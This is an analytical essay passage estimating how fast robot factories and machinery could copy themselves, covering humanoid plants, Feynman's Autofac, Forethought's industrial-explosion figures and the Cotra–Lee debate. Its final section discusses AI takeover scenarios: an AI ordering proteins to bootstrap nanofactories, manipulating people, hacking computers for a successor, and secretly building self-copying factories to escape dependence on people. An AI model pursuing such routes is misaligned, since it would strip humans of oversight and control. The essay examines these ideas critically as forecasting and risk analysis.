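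Robots were assembling robots long before this. At a Fanuc plant in Japan, a two-armed robot puts together smaller ones. According to an often-repeated account, the plant was making about 50 robots a day by the early 2000s and could run unsupervised for up to 30 days. The table compares it with the newer plants.

| Plant | Product | What does the assembly | Stated or planned output |
|---|---|---|---|
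| Fanuc, early 2000s | Industrial arms | Industrial robots | About 50 a day |
| UBTECH, Liuzhou | Full-size humanoids | Arms, assisted by other machines and very probably people | 48 per eight-hour shift |
| XPENG | Full-size humanoids | Mostly automatic machines | 192 per eight-hour shift at full capacity |
| Agile Robots | Arms and humanoids | Robots for some stages, people for hands and final assembly | Up to 2,000 small humanoids in 2027 |

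The last figure, from Reuters' *Germany’s Agile to make up to 2,000 humanoid robots with Nvidia* (2026), covers only a model for universities and company laboratories.

Fanuc automated so much so early partly because its product is easier to assemble. An industrial arm usually has six joints and no hand. According to Gasgoo's *XPENG Robot Production Line Officially Activated* (2026), IRON has 76 degrees of freedom, or separate ways it can move, and 42 of them are in its two hands. Fanuc also makes its own motors and controllers, though it buys chips, bearings and many of its gearboxes. In that respect, it is closer to making its own robots than a plant that only assembles humanoids. Yet after a quarter of a century, Fanuc's robots still don't multiply by themselves, because the company builds as many as its customers order.

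### Final assembly and the supply chain

"Robots build robots" can be true of the last stage of production and false of the stages before it. XPENG's planned rate illustrates how much happens earlier. One robot every two and a half minutes is 24 an hour. If each degree of freedom needs its own motor, the line will use

24 × 76 = 1,824

motors an hour, or one every two seconds. Other factories have to wind the coils, make the magnets, cut the gears and grind the bearings at that speed. The line would also need 72 of XPENG's Turing chips an hour, since each robot has three. XPENG designs these chips but has no foundry of its own. IRON has a solid-state battery as well, and somebody must make its cells.

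Agile Robots depends on outside suppliers too. The company said in 2025 that it would manufacture Agile ONE "in-house in Germany", but Ciupek (2026), in *GTC in Berlin*, reports that its new small humanoid runs on Nvidia's Jetson computer. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of Nvidia's chips. Koetsier credits "Chinese supply chain speed" for part of Agile Robots' progress. According to heise online's *Munich robotics company Agile Robots showcases its first humanoid robot*, the company did not reveal which actuators (the motor units that move the joints) it had used in Agile ONE when the robot first appeared.

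Robot manufacturers depend heavily on China for parts. In April 2025 Elon Musk told investors that Chinese export controls on rare-earth magnets were affecting production of Tesla's Optimus humanoid. Morgan Stanley estimated that year that the parts for one Optimus would cost about $46,000 with Chinese suppliers and $131,000 without them. A manufacturer could apparently avoid Chinese suppliers at nearly three times the cost, but it would still have to buy the parts from other companies.

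These estimates also suggest that final assembly contributes little. If assembling a humanoid takes 30 hours at $20 an hour, the labour costs $600, against $46,000 for parts, so a robot that did the whole job would make about 1.3% of itself by value. It would do even worse on the score by Lee, Moses and Chirikjian. Its simplest part is a screw and its most complex is a processor with billions of transistors, so the score's first factor is close to zero even if assembly is fully automated.

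At almost every stage, some robots help to make the parts of other robots. Motor and battery factories are full of automatic machines, and chip foundries use robots to carry nearly every wafer. Industrial robots are also plentiful. Kanchwala quotes official figures showing that China produced 98,677 in July 2026, so UBTECH's annual capacity equals about three days of that output. People still set up the machines, repair them, and do the jobs that are too awkward or too rare to automate.

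The Liuzhou factory also doesn't copy itself. It makes humanoids, but the plant consists of robot arms, vehicles, worktables, an automated warehouse, a building and software developed with Siemens. For full self-replication, robots would have to build and equip new factories, including those that make the motors and chips. No single factory would need to do everything, since an industry can copy itself as a whole, but robots would have to take over the remaining human jobs throughout the industry, many of which depend on hands.

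### Hands

The specifications of robot hands have improved a great deal. Agile Robots' chief executive, Zhaopeng Chen, told The Robot Report that Agile ONE can manipulate a tiny screw and operate a power tool, with force sensors in its finger joints and touch sensors in its fingertips. heise online, which had seen videos of it picking up small objects such as screws, wrote that it still had to prove itself at delicate assembly. Nine months later, people were still assembling the hands at the company's own plant. Agile Robots has every reason to use its robots there if they can do the job, so its use of people is better evidence of what the hands can do than the specifications or the videos.

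The best-documented factory trial involved handling parts, not fastening them. At BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, a humanoid called Figure 02 put sheet-metal parts into position for welding. Rova reports that it moved more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 operating hours over ten months, which is

90,000 / 1,250 = 72

an hour, or one every 50 seconds. That is a respectable record of endurance for a humanoid. BMW spoke of millimetre precision, and Figure, the robot's maker, gave the tolerance for placing the parts as 5 mm. A shaft that fits closely into a motor may have only a few hundredths of a millimetre to spare, and the hand pushing it has to notice when it sticks. BMW moved on to a second trial in Leipzig in 2026, with a robot from the company Hexagon.

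Assembly is also unforgiving because errors multiply. If a job has n steps and the robot completes each with probability p, it finishes the whole job without a mistake with probability p<sup>n</sup>. For a hand that takes 200 steps to assemble,

0.99<sup>200</sup> ≈ 13%, and 0.999<sup>200</sup> ≈ 82%.

A robot that gets each step right 99 times in 100 would look excellent in a demonstration, but it would spoil most of the robot hands it tried to build. This calculation assumes that the robot cannot correct its mistakes. A robot that notices errors and recovers from them, as people do when they drop a screw and pick it up, could manage with a much lower success rate per step.

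Engineers disagree about what is holding the robots back. Christa (2026) visited Agile Robots for *Wo hierzulande Roboter Roboter bauen* and found that the main bottleneck was training data. Language models can learn from existing text, but no comparable store of records of hands at work exists, so companies have to create one. Agile Robots collects data in Munich with robot arms, partly by having people control robots remotely. Faisal reports that XPENG has a 50,000-square-metre "data factory" for the same purpose. It is more than three times the size of UBTECH's whole plant.

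The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in a 2025 essay, *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, that much of this data is of the wrong kind. Human hands rely heavily on touch, which videos of people working don't record. Brooks cites an estimate of about 17,000 touch receptors in each hand, while IRON has a little over 1,500 touch-sensing points on its entire body. A robot may not need as many as a person, since a force sensor in the wrist or finger joint can detect a jammed part without any skin. Still, Brooks's argument would explain why the robots are much better at carrying boxes than at fitting cables, which bend and slip in ways that are hard to see.

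Manufacturers can avoid much of the problem by redesigning the product. If parts snap together, arrive in trays and go in from above, a simple gripper can assemble them. This is probably how XPENG automated most of its line without dexterous humanoids. The approach suits products made in the thousands, because the volume repays the cost of special tools. A self-copying industry would most need dexterity for two jobs where the approach works badly: building the machinery inside a new factory, much of which engineers make only once or a few times, and repairing machines that have failed in unexpected ways.

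## Estimates of how fast ordinary-sized machinery could copy itself

If robots could do both of those jobs, machinery could multiply without waiting for people. Nobody has built such a system, so every estimate of its growth rate is calculated. In the two most detailed calculations, the doubling time is five weeks for a box of small machine tools and about a year for industry as a whole.

### A machine shop in a box

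In *It's time for a self-reproducing machine* (2024), Carl Feynman, an engineer and the son of the physicist Richard Feynman, proposes the Autofac, a metal shed one metre on a side that would weigh about 50 kg. It would contain a two-armed robot 30 cm tall, a mill, a lathe, a grinder, a small oven, and equipment for winding motors, drawing wire, rolling sheet metal and making ball bearings. Most of the AI controlling it would run in a distant data centre.

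To get a copy, someone puts a 60 kg package of steel castings, electronics and other parts through a door at one end. The Autofac builds a second shed against its other door, then spends about a month filling it with machines. By weight, the inputs are 92% steel, 6% lubricant and cutting fluid, and 2% everything else, including copper wire, furnace clay, grinding wheels and all the electronics. Feynman estimated these percentages by scaling down the American economy, not by adding up a parts list.

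The idea that a machine shop can copy itself is older. Freitas and Merkle report that William Bradley, a consultant to NASA, concluded in 1980 that a shop with skilled operators and enough raw material could copy itself completely. Feynman's addition is to replace the operators with AI.

### Where the five weeks come from

Feynman first estimates how long one machinist would take to build a machine shop. He takes the price of all the machines, subtracts the cost of the steel, and treats the rest as wages. The answer is about a year. A professional machinist agreed with this figure, which Feynman counts as weak evidence. He then makes three adjustments:

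1 year × 1/5 × 1/4 × 2 = 0.1 year ≈ 5 weeks.

The factor of 1/5 is for size, because the Autofac's tools are a fifth as long as ordinary ones and smaller machines process their own weight faster. The 1/4 is for working all 168 hours a week instead of about 40. The 2 allows for a robot clumsier than a person.

The adjustment for working hours is safe as long as the machines rarely stop. The adjustment for size is reasonable for cutting metal, but measuring a small part or diagnosing a small jam isn't five times faster. The adjustment for clumsiness is a guess.

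The machinist's year is probably the weakest figure, because prices reflect the productivity of specialised factories. Suppose a bearing costs $5 and labour costs $40 an hour. The price can then include at most 7.5 minutes of work, or 12.5 hours for a hundred bearings. A robot that grinds its own balls and rings might need eight hours for each bearing, or 800 hours for the hundred, which is 40% of a machinist's working year. Feynman included the attachments for bearings, screws and motors to reduce the risk of underestimating the work, and said his estimate would be too low if he had forgotten some very productive machine.

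The table shows what happens when these assumptions change.

| Assumption | Copying time |
|---|---|
| Feynman's figures | 5 weeks |
| Small size speeds up only half the work | 16 weeks |
| Small size gives no speed-up | 6 months |
| Robot takes 10 times as long as a machinist, not twice | 6 months |
| Shop contains 10 machinist-years of work, not one | 1 year |
| 10 machinist-years, and a robot 10 times slower | 5 years |

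Whether a machine shop would take five weeks or five years to copy itself therefore depends mainly on how much work goes into making one and how slowly robots do that work, and nobody has measured either.

### Comparison with other proposals

The trend line that Freitas and Merkle fitted to living things and proposed replicators gives a rough check on such estimates. Their other examples include the auxon, a solar-powered replicator that Klaus Lackner and Christopher Wendt proposed, and a space probe that Freitas designed.

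| Proposal | Mass | Proposed copying time | Time from the trend line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auxon | 20 kg | 20 weeks | 14 months |
| Autofac | 50 kg | 5 weeks | 18 months |
| Full-size machine shop run by robots | 6.25 tonnes | 6 months | 5 years |
| NASA lunar factory | 100 tons | 1 year | 10 years |
| Freitas's space probe | 443 tons | 54 years | 15 years |

The Autofac is furthest from the line, copying itself about 15 times faster than the line predicts. That isn't a strong objection, since the line mostly describes animals and plants, and the other proposals differ from it by factors of 3 to 10. The Autofac also starts with steel and finished electronics, which gives it an advantage over most of the other proposals. Freitas and Merkle separately guess that an ordinary machine shop would need months to a year to copy itself, which is consistent with Feynman's figure of six months for a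 full-size shop.

### Objections from people who make things

Several readers of Feynman's proposal had worked in manufacturing, and he answered many of them. One pointed out that tools for cutting steel wear out quickly and are a major cost. Modern shops use carbide, which the Autofac could not make. Feynman would go back to hardened steel, which a machinist can soften with heat, cut to shape, harden again and use to cut ordinary steel. Another reader replied that high-speed steel, the usual kind, contains uncommon metals. Someone would have to supply those too, though only in small amounts.

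Feynman also hopes to manage with about six alloys and four sizes of screw. A reader objected that specialised machines are the efficient way to make many parts. The core of a motor, for example, is a stack of thin steel plates, and milling every plate would take far too long. Feynman agreed that milling them would be "madness" and said he had included a machine for rolling sheet. But the Autofac would still need a way to stamp the plates out of the sheet.

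Feynman gave a better answer to a reader who asked about precision. He said the Autofac could improve on its own rough tools as toolmakers did between about 1750 and 1840, largely by lapping (rubbing surfaces together with abrasive powder), which a robot arm could do. While answering, he noticed that he had omitted abrasive powder from his list of inputs. This was simple to correct, but it shows how easy it is to leave something off such a list.

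Furnaces are another example. Centauri Dreams' *What the Comments Taught Me* (2026), which is about self-replicating space probes, calls heat-resistant linings an unsolved problem because the furnaces that make them need linings themselves. A reader who works in the industry guessed that a solution would take a decade or two to develop. The Autofac avoids the problem by importing the clay.

It also imports its processors, cameras, radios, voltage converters and motor controllers. They make up a tiny part of the machine's weight, but Feynman accepted a reader's point that they are worth far more per kilogram than steel. If the steel costs $1 a kilogram and the electronics cost $1,000 in total, steel makes up 92% of the inputs by weight and about 5% by cost. Using simpler chips wouldn't help much, because even 1980s chips require a couple of dozen exotic, very pure materials, as another reader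 noted.

### Why automated machine shops still need people

The most informative objection came from a reader whose former employer had spent more than a decade trying to automate the machining of metal parts. Its robotic cells often ran for six hours or more without help. But once or twice a shift, someone had to change the cutting edges with a screwdriver, then spend 30 to 60 minutes getting the parts back to the right size. Some cells needed a person to clear tangled metal shavings every 15 minutes. If a part was slightly dirty when the machine measured it, the machine made a wrong correction and spoiled the next one or two parts. The driverless carts meant to carry parts between cells stood idle for over ten years.

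The cells were still more productive than manual work, and the company made a lot of money. Most of the work was already automatic, but the rest needed people on every shift.

Feynman thinks a pair of robot arms could do these jobs, and that fixing a software fault once would fix it for every Autofac. He admits that the total amount of human help matters, since a billion Autofacs that each needed ten minutes of a person's time per copy would occupy about 800,000 full-time operators. He therefore needs requests for help per machine to fall faster than the number of machines rises, which he calls "a hope and only a hope".

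The same reader estimated that a system able to make almost any metal part would take 100 to 1,000 person-years of work by excellent engineers. At $300,000 per person-year, that is $30 million to $300 million, which a large company could easily afford. That money would not cover the processes that make wire-drawing dies, circuit boards, plastics and lubricants.

Some readers in 2024 also doubted that AI could plan a long job and know when it had finished. AI agents have since become much better at long tasks, so this objection is now weaker than the ones about hands and materials. Feynman said in the discussion that the plan probably needs AI near or above human level, and he expected it to take many years of work.

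### Would a simpler economy grow faster?

Another criticism is that industry already makes its own equipment, and that engineers chose carbide, plastics and human maintenance because they save money. Replacing them with worse alternatives should therefore make the system less productive.

Feynman argues that rapid copying can outweigh low efficiency. He compares one Autofac, which doubles every five weeks, with one full-size robot shop, which doubles every 25 weeks. After a year there would be about 1,000 Autofacs, together weighing 50 tonnes, and four shops, together weighing 25 tonnes. After two years, he expects 50,000 tonnes of Autofacs and 100 tonnes of shops.

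This works if the five-week estimate is right. If leaving out specialised machines multiplies the work by ten, the Autofac takes a year to copy itself, longer than a full-size shop that keeps them. Simplification is only useful if it doesn't add more time than the small size saves, and the five-week estimate assumes that it adds none.

Another reader, Jackson Wagner, asked why anyone on Earth would start with a one-metre box. He argued that a ship can carry a complete set of factories, with many types of alloy and tool, and that a capable AI could easily manage the extra complexity. Feynman accepts that putting humanoid robots into existing factories, and gradually replacing the workers who build the robots, might succeed first.

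### A billion Autofacs on Baffin Island

Feynman would place the first Autofac on Baffin Island, a cold, windy and thinly populated part of the Canadian Arctic. Ten doublings a year give

2<sup>10</sup> ≈ 1,000 machines after one year, and 2<sup>30</sup> ≈ 1 billion after three.

People would supply steel and electricity at first. After a year the Autofacs would start building windmills and a steel mill. From then on, each copy would need only a "starter pack" of electronics and other small items, weighing about a kilogram.

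The arithmetic for the doublings is right, but supplying the packs would be hard. The last doubling needs half of the billion packs, so factories would have to deliver 500 million in five weeks. That is about 14 million a day, four times the rate at which the world makes smartphones. Each copy also needs about 3.6 kg of lubricant, which can't fit into a one-kilogram pack.

Steel for a billion Autofacs would take only about a third of current world production. Feynman assumes that a mill with a one-cubic-metre furnace could supply 15,000 Autofacs, so a billion would need about 67,000 mills, which together would make around 660 million tonnes a year. Feynman didn't calculate how much electricity this would take. Making steel with hydrogen takes roughly 4 kilowatt-hours per kilogram, or 220 kilowatt-hours for one Autofac's steel, and the Autofac itself uses about 2,600 kilowatt-hours to make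 a copy.

That consumption is the bigger difficulty. Each Autofac draws 3 kW continuously, so a billion would need 3 terawatts. The world generates about 31,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, an average of 3.5 terawatts, and the Autofacs would use 85% as much. Feynman allows 400,000 square kilometres for them, which means the wind farms would have to produce

3 × 10<sup>12</sup> W / 4 × 10<sup>11</sup> m² = 7.5 watts per square metre.

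Large wind farms average about 1 to 2. At that density the island could power between 130 and 270 million Autofacs.

Building the windmills would also slow growth long before the land ran out. A modern turbine contains roughly 120 tonnes of steel per megawatt of rated power and produces about a third of that power on average. Supplying an Autofac with an average of 3 kW therefore takes about a tonne of steel, 20 times the Autofac's own mass. Even if an Autofac could make turbine parts five times as fast, by weight, as it makes machine tools, it would need 20 weeks to build its share of a turbine. Adding the five weeks it needs to copy itself gives a doubling time of 25 weeks. If this applied from the second year, there would be about 18,000 Autofacs after three years instead of a billion.

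Feynman expected a few giant windmills to solve this, since he thought a windmill's power rises with the fifth power of its height. A reader corrected him. The area swept by the blades rises with the square of the height and the wind speed with about its seventh root, and power depends on the cube of the speed:

h² × (h<sup>1/7</sup>)³ ≈ h<sup>2.4</sup>.

The material rises with something closer to h³, so giant windmills save labour more than steel. Feynman thanked him for the correction.

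### Forethought's industrial explosion

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) applies similar reasoning to all of industry. Forethought, a research organisation that studies how advanced AI might change society, calls it a rough research note. The note assumes that AI can already do any thinking job, and that AI's growth in the physical world then goes through three stages.

First, AI directs human workers through cameras and earpieces, plans their work and runs their firms. Forethought estimates that better work would double output, better-run firms would triple it, and office workers moving to manual jobs would double it again. Together these would multiply output by 12, which Forethought rounds to 10. Robots then take over the physical work and build more robots and factories. Finally, nanotechnology makes the machines much smaller and faster.

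Forethought expects the factories to copy themselves only as a group. *Toward deep automation* similarly argues that machines making machines need not mean hordes of robots building robots.

For the robot stage, Forethought estimates the doubling time in two ways. One compares what factories contain with what they produce. In 2022, American manufacturing used $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment and added $2.6 trillion of value, so it would take

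5.4 / 2.6 ≈ 2 years

to produce as much as it contains. (Forethought prints the ratio upside down and the trillions as billions, but its result is correct.) About half of the cost of production is labour, which robots would have to replace, but factories could run day and night, and Forethought expects this to more than make up for it. It then divides the two years by 2 to 4 because AI would manage the factories better, and arrives at about a year or less.

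This treats new machines as idle until the whole copy is finished, and also leaves out most of the time it takes to build a factory. Both can be included. If each dollar of capital produces b dollars of new capital a year, and new factories take D years to build, capital grows at a rate r that satisfies

r = b e<sup>−rD</sup>,

and the doubling time is 0.69/r. The table gives the result in years.

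| New capital per dollar of capital each year | Factories built instantly | Factories built in 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| $0.48, as now | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| Twice as much | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| Four times as much | 0.4 | 1.0 |

At today's productivity, the two omissions roughly cancel out, so Forethought's estimate of two years is about right. But its estimates of six months to a year should be 12 to 18 months, unless AI also makes construction much faster.

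The $5.4 trillion also leaves out the mines, power stations, railways and ports that factories depend on. In rich countries, total capital is worth roughly three years of output, though much of it is housing. An industry that also had to reproduce its suppliers would probably double more slowly than manufacturing alone.

The other method estimates how soon a humanoid robot could earn back its price. Forethought starts with a manual worker's pay of $40,000 a year, multiplies by three for working day and night and by two for above-average skill, and gets $240,000. A $100,000 robot would then pay for itself in five months. But that price assumes existing factories. If the number of robots doubled every year, companies would need new factories every year, and the cost of those factories, which they now spread over ten years, would fall on one year's production. Forethought therefore lengthens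 the estimate to one or two years, then shortens it again because AI would replace expensive engineers.

Forethought puts less weight on this method, with good reason. A robot earns six times a worker's wage only if it can do everything the worker does, and current humanoids' hands are not good enough for many jobs. Forethought also gives the overall result inconsistently, as about a year in one place and "a few years" in another. For comparison, the world's stock of robots last doubled in six years.

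### Learning rates and the fastest possible growth

Forethought expects growth to speed up because an industry's costs usually fall as it produces more. It collects estimates of how many times production must double for costs to halve. The estimates are about three doublings for the whole economy, between one and ten for the chemical industry, and about one for robots, though the investment firm behind the robot figure gave no raw data. Forethought reasons that if robots cost half as much to make, they can multiply twice as fast.

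The consequences are extreme. Let the initial doubling time be T, and suppose it halves after every k doublings. Then the total time for all future doublings is

kT + kT/2 + kT/4 + … = 2kT.

With T at one year and k at 3, the formula gives an infinite number of robots after six years. Forethought caps the number at what 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth could power, about 100 trillion robots if each uses as little energy as a human body. At that cap, the doubling time is a few hours in its middle estimate and less than a second in its most aggressive one. Forethought doesn't take these figures literally, and puts the lower limit on doubling time at days or weeks because fruit flies can double their numbers in about a day and rats in six weeks.

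Evolution may not have found the fastest possible design. But fruit flies get many of the chemicals they need ready-made from rotting fruit, just as the Autofac gets its electronics ready-made. Plants such as duckweed are a fairer comparison because they need little more than light, water, air and minerals. They can double in a few days, so fast growth from simple materials is possible, but no factory works the way they do.

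The learning rates measure cost, but a cheaper machine doesn't necessarily take less time to make. A modern chip spends around three months in the foundry, and concrete takes weeks to reach full strength. Forethought's figure of 0.2 doublings for computer chips comes from a study that measured research spending instead of the number of chips made. Chip costs fall by 20–30% with each doubling of the number made, so halving them takes two to three doublings. The rates might also underestimate progress, since they come from industries run by people and AI might learn more from each doubling.

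### Energy and mining

Growth also needs energy. A solar panel has to run for about a year to produce the energy that went into making it. If panels are the only source of power and a fraction f of their output goes into making more panels, their number doubles in

0.69 × (payback time) / f.

With an energy payback time of one year, the doubling time is eight months if all the energy goes into making more panels. If only a quarter goes into panels and the rest runs mines, robots and data centres, it is 2.8 years. So with today's panels, an industry that ran only on solar power could not double every few weeks, however good its robots were. Payback times have fallen and could fall further. A growing robot industry could also start with the world's existing electricity, so this limit would matter more later on, or to anyone trying to grow without access to a grid.

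Mining is a similar problem. Forethought points out that shortages of materials have never capped economic growth, because people found substitutes, used less or mined more. But the world economy grows by about 3% a year, which leaves decades for these adjustments. An industry that doubles every year must add as much capacity in one year as it built in all previous years, but a new mine commonly takes more than ten years to go from discovery to production.

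Some materials would run short much sooner than others. A billion humanoid robots weighing 70 kg each would total 70 million tonnes, less than 4% of the world's annual steel production. But if each contained 2.5 kg of rare-earth magnets, they would need 2.5 million tonnes of magnets, about ten years of current production. Designers could use motors without such magnets, but those motors are usually heavier for the same force. Such shortages would probably slow growth for some years at a time without stopping it.

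### How long AI would need human workers

All these estimates assume that robots can do every physical job. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a discussion in the magazine *Asterisk*, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagree about when that might happen. Cotra works at METR, which tests the abilities of AI systems, and Lee is a journalist who has covered robots and self-driving cars for years. They discuss "self-sufficient AI", meaning AI with enough robots, mines, power stations and chip factories to keep growing if every human died.

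Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee's median estimate is 50 years, with less than a 10% chance that it happens within 20 years and a 10 or 20% chance that it never does.

Much of their disagreement is about what holds robots back. Cotra thinks the main limit is their intelligence, which is improving quickly, and that companies already make thousands of usable bodies. Lee thinks the bodies are also inadequate, especially the hands, and break down too often. He recalls visiting a company whose delivery robots already worked well on pavements. He expected them to be common soon, but six years later they still weren't. Even with a good prototype, he expects it would take 10 to 20 years to make hundreds of millions of cheap, reliable humanoids.

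Lee's point about breakdowns has a large effect on growth. Suppose robots that never wear out would double every year, a growth rate of 0.69. If they last an average of L years instead, the rate falls to

0.69 − 1/L.

Robots that last ten years would double in number in about 14 months, and robots that last two years would take 3.6 years. Robots that lasted less than about 17 months would wear out faster than they could replace themselves. The humanoid that BMW tried in Spartanburg ran for about 1,250 hours, or seven and a half weeks of continuous work, though it had not necessarily worn out by then. Forethought's calculation does not include wear.

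Lee also raises the problem of knowledge that nobody has written down. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI on much of this knowledge by then, because doing so is profitable, and that a capable AI could work out the rest by trial and error. Both could be right, since trial and error would work but each trial in a chip factory can take weeks.

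Cotra and Lee come closer to agreeing on a weaker milestone, in which AI directs everything but still needs some people. Cotra guesses that AI now depends on tens of millions of workers, and thinks that thousands might eventually be enough. Lee thinks it would take far more, because the jobs that robots can't finish are scattered. If a robot at a mine in Chile does 99% of the work, somebody still has to be at that mine for the other 1%. Cotra would like researchers to go through chip production, power and mining step by step, count the people each step needs, and track the number over time, which would be much better evidence than either forecast.

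### What a calculation can establish

Forethought's two-year figure is the most secure of these estimates because it is based on existing factories. American manufacturing produces about as much value in two years as its buildings and equipment are worth. Doubling in a few years therefore doesn't require faster machines than today's, provided that robots can do the work and supplies keep up. Doubling in five weeks would require machines that nobody has demonstrated.

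The uncertainty in a figure like Feynman's is also larger than it looks, because errors multiply. If the machinist's year, the speed-up from size and the clumsiness of the robot could each be wrong by a factor of three either way, the combined error is typically a factor of

3<sup>√3</sup> ≈ 7,

so the copying time could plausibly be anything from five days to eight months. That still assumes the list of parts and processes is complete. If something is missing and nobody supplies it, the Autofac stops. RepRaps, too, multiplied far more slowly than their printing speed allowed, because each new one needed bought parts and a willing builder.

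A fairly cheap experiment could replace the most doubtful numbers with measurements. One reader advised Feynman to begin with a remotely controlled system or one that handles only part of the process. An operator could use a pair of robot arms to make one small lathe from castings, steel bar and bought electronics, and record the hours, the spoiled parts, and every time a person had to reach in and help.

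## Whether advanced physical capability requires nanotechnology

People who think that great physical power requires molecular machines usually draw on Eric Drexler and Eliezer Yudkowsky. In the works they cite, Drexler argued that such machines would be better than ordinary ones and Yudkowsky argued that they would be sufficient, but neither argued that they were necessary. A molecular machine might in theory copy itself in minutes, while Carl Feynman's ordinary-sized Autofac would take five weeks if his estimates are right.

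### Drexler's case for building with molecules

All technology before nanotechnology, from flint tools to silicon chips, moves atoms in huge numbers at once. In *Engines of Creation 2.0*, an updated edition of his 1986 book, Drexler (2023) calls this "bulk technology" and contrasts it with a molecular technology that "will handle individual atoms and molecules with control and precision".

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares explain the difference with toy bricks in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, a web page that accompanies their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Ordinary chemistry is like shaking a bag of bricks and keeping whatever sticks together. A living cell does better by joining small ready-made groups of bricks (amino acids) in a set order to make proteins. Drexler wanted machines that could put each brick exactly where the designer chose, a process called mechanosynthesis.

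The assembler Drexler proposed in 1986 was a factory smaller than a cell, with conveyor belts inside and arms outside for building replicas. Freitas and Merkle describe one such design with about a billion atoms. Each arm would handle a million atoms a second, so the machine could copy itself in under 15 minutes. Forty doublings would then take ten hours and produce a trillion machines.

Each machine would weigh about as much as a billion carbon atoms, or 2 × 10<sup>−17</sup> kg, so the trillion machines would together weigh about 20 milligrams, as much as a grain of rice. They would float in a "special chemical bath" that supplied their fuel and raw-material molecules. Like RepRap, this very fast replicator would therefore need somebody else to make part of what it needs.

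Drexler himself wrote that assemblers "will not be able to build everything that could exist". The economist Robin Hanson recounts in *Dreams of Autarky* (2001) that Drexler later moved from tiny machines roaming the landscape to general-purpose factories the size of a refrigerator. In the Foresight Institute book chapter *Working with Nanotechnology*, Drexler and his co-authors promise good products at low cost and with little pollution. These benefits are reasons to prefer molecular manufacturing, but they don't affect whether ordinary factories could copy themselves.

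### Enough, or the only way?

Yudkowsky's June 2022 essay *AGI Ruin* contains the best-known use of nanotechnology in arguments about AI. He claims that a sufficiently powerful AI could easily reach "overpowering capabilities independent of human infrastructure". His usual example is nanotechnology, because other people had already made detailed estimates of the least it could achieve, and he considers those lower bounds enough to support his claim. In his scenario, the AI orders proteins from a commercial supplier and somebody mixes them. The proteins then form a first tiny factory, which builds better machinery.

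Yudkowsky's claim is that nanotechnology would be sufficient, not that it is necessary. His next point confirms this reading, because he lists designing nanotechnology as only one of several abilities that would make an AI dangerous. The others include manipulating people and building a smarter successor on computers the AI has broken into.

The 2025 book relies on nanotechnology even less. Yudkowsky and Soares still think a superintelligence could probably develop it, because they expect the work to be mostly thinking, with a fairly short period of experiments. But they write on the accompanying page that this guess "isn't critical to the argument we make in the book", and the AI in the book's takeover scenario has no general ability to build with atoms. Holden Karnofsky had already argued in the Cold Takes post *AI could defeat all of us combined* that AI systems could be dangerous without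 being superintelligent.

The stronger claim, that only nanotechnology would work, depends on added conditions. For example, an AI that wants to do without people needs its own industry to supply its computers with electricity and spare parts. If it builds ordinary factories, people will see them and may object while the AI still depends on the public grid. Rival AIs may also catch up in the meantime. Nanotechnology can look like the only answer because it would remove all of these difficulties at once, though a builder with time, permission or no rivals doesn't face all of them.

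### Would molecular machines work?

If large, fast and independent physical power required molecular nanotechnology, and molecular nanotechnology were impossible, nobody could ever have such power. The dispute over whether nanotechnology is feasible therefore matters, but such power might not require nanotechnology whether or not it is feasible.

The Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley thought assemblers were physically impossible. *Drexler Smalley Debate*, which the chemistry magazine C&EN published in 2003, introduces his two main objections. The "fat fingers" problem is that controlling a reaction requires controlling several atoms at once, and an assembler's fingers, which are also made of atoms, would not all fit. The "sticky fingers" problem is that an atom might bond to a finger and not come off.

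In an open letter published by the Foresight Institute, Drexler replied that assemblers "neither have nor need" such fingers. Enzymes and ribosomes (the parts of a cell that make proteins) have none either. They hold whole reactive molecules in the right position, and the molecules then react. Smalley then argued that such controlled chemistry needs water. In the Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology* (2004), Drexler answered that he had not found a single scientist willing to endorse this claim. I think Drexler had the stronger argument about fingers, but refuting an objection is much easier than building an assembler.

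The physicist Richard Jones raised a different difficulty in his book *Soft Machines*. A reader of *If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right* summarises it as the view that random thermal motion and self-assembly suit this scale better than rigid machinery. The size of the problem depends on stiffness. Heat makes the tip of an arm jitter by about

√(k<sub>B</sub>T / s),

where k<sub>B</sub>T is the thermal energy, about 4 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules at room temperature, and s is the arm's stiffness. At 10 newtons per metre the jitter is 0.02 nanometres, small compared with the 0.15 nanometres between bonded carbon atoms in diamond. At 0.1 newtons per metre, it is 0.2 nanometres, and the arm can't reliably aim at one atom. Drexler's designs use diamond-like materials partly for this reason. The catch is that making the first stiff arm seems to require a tool of much the same kind.

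Experiments have shown that the basic operation is possible. In 2003 a Japanese group used the tip of a microscope to pull a single silicon atom out of a surface and put one back. But at one atom a minute, a machine of a billion atoms would take 1,900 years to build. The same reader, who had followed Freitas and Merkle's research on building diamond this way, reports that the work struggled for years and then gradually stopped because the surfaces were hard to work with. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, whose author consulted the experimental physicist Philip Moriarty, is also sceptical. An older review by the foundation Open Philanthropy found no consensus on feasibility and little academic work aimed directly at the goal, although related fields such as DNA nanotechnology were active.

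By December 2026 no laboratory had announced a working assembler. The molecular machinery in cells can copy itself, but it is still unclear whether anyone can build a harder, more general kind, or how soon. A capable AI might shorten the work a great deal, but nobody yet knows whether the work would then take months or decades.

### Ordinary factories as a substitute

*If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right* argues that it matters little whether advanced physical capability requires nanotechnology. Its author, who admits to knowing little physics, drops one assumption after another and claims to reach much the same result each time.

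First, so many designs for small machines are possible that an argument against one of Drexler's hardly affects the rest. Second, even if nothing can beat biology at the molecular scale, engineers might still design organisms that build large machines, as people do. Third, even without engineered organisms, there could still be robotic factories that copy themselves. According to the post, these "have very similar practical implications to Drexlerian nanotechnology" and would be enough to replace human civilisation.

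The post uses Feynman's figure of five weeks for the machines to double in number. It adds that an ordinary factory could make the first copies, perhaps in secret. Starting with 1,000 machines instead of one would save ten doublings, or 50 weeks.

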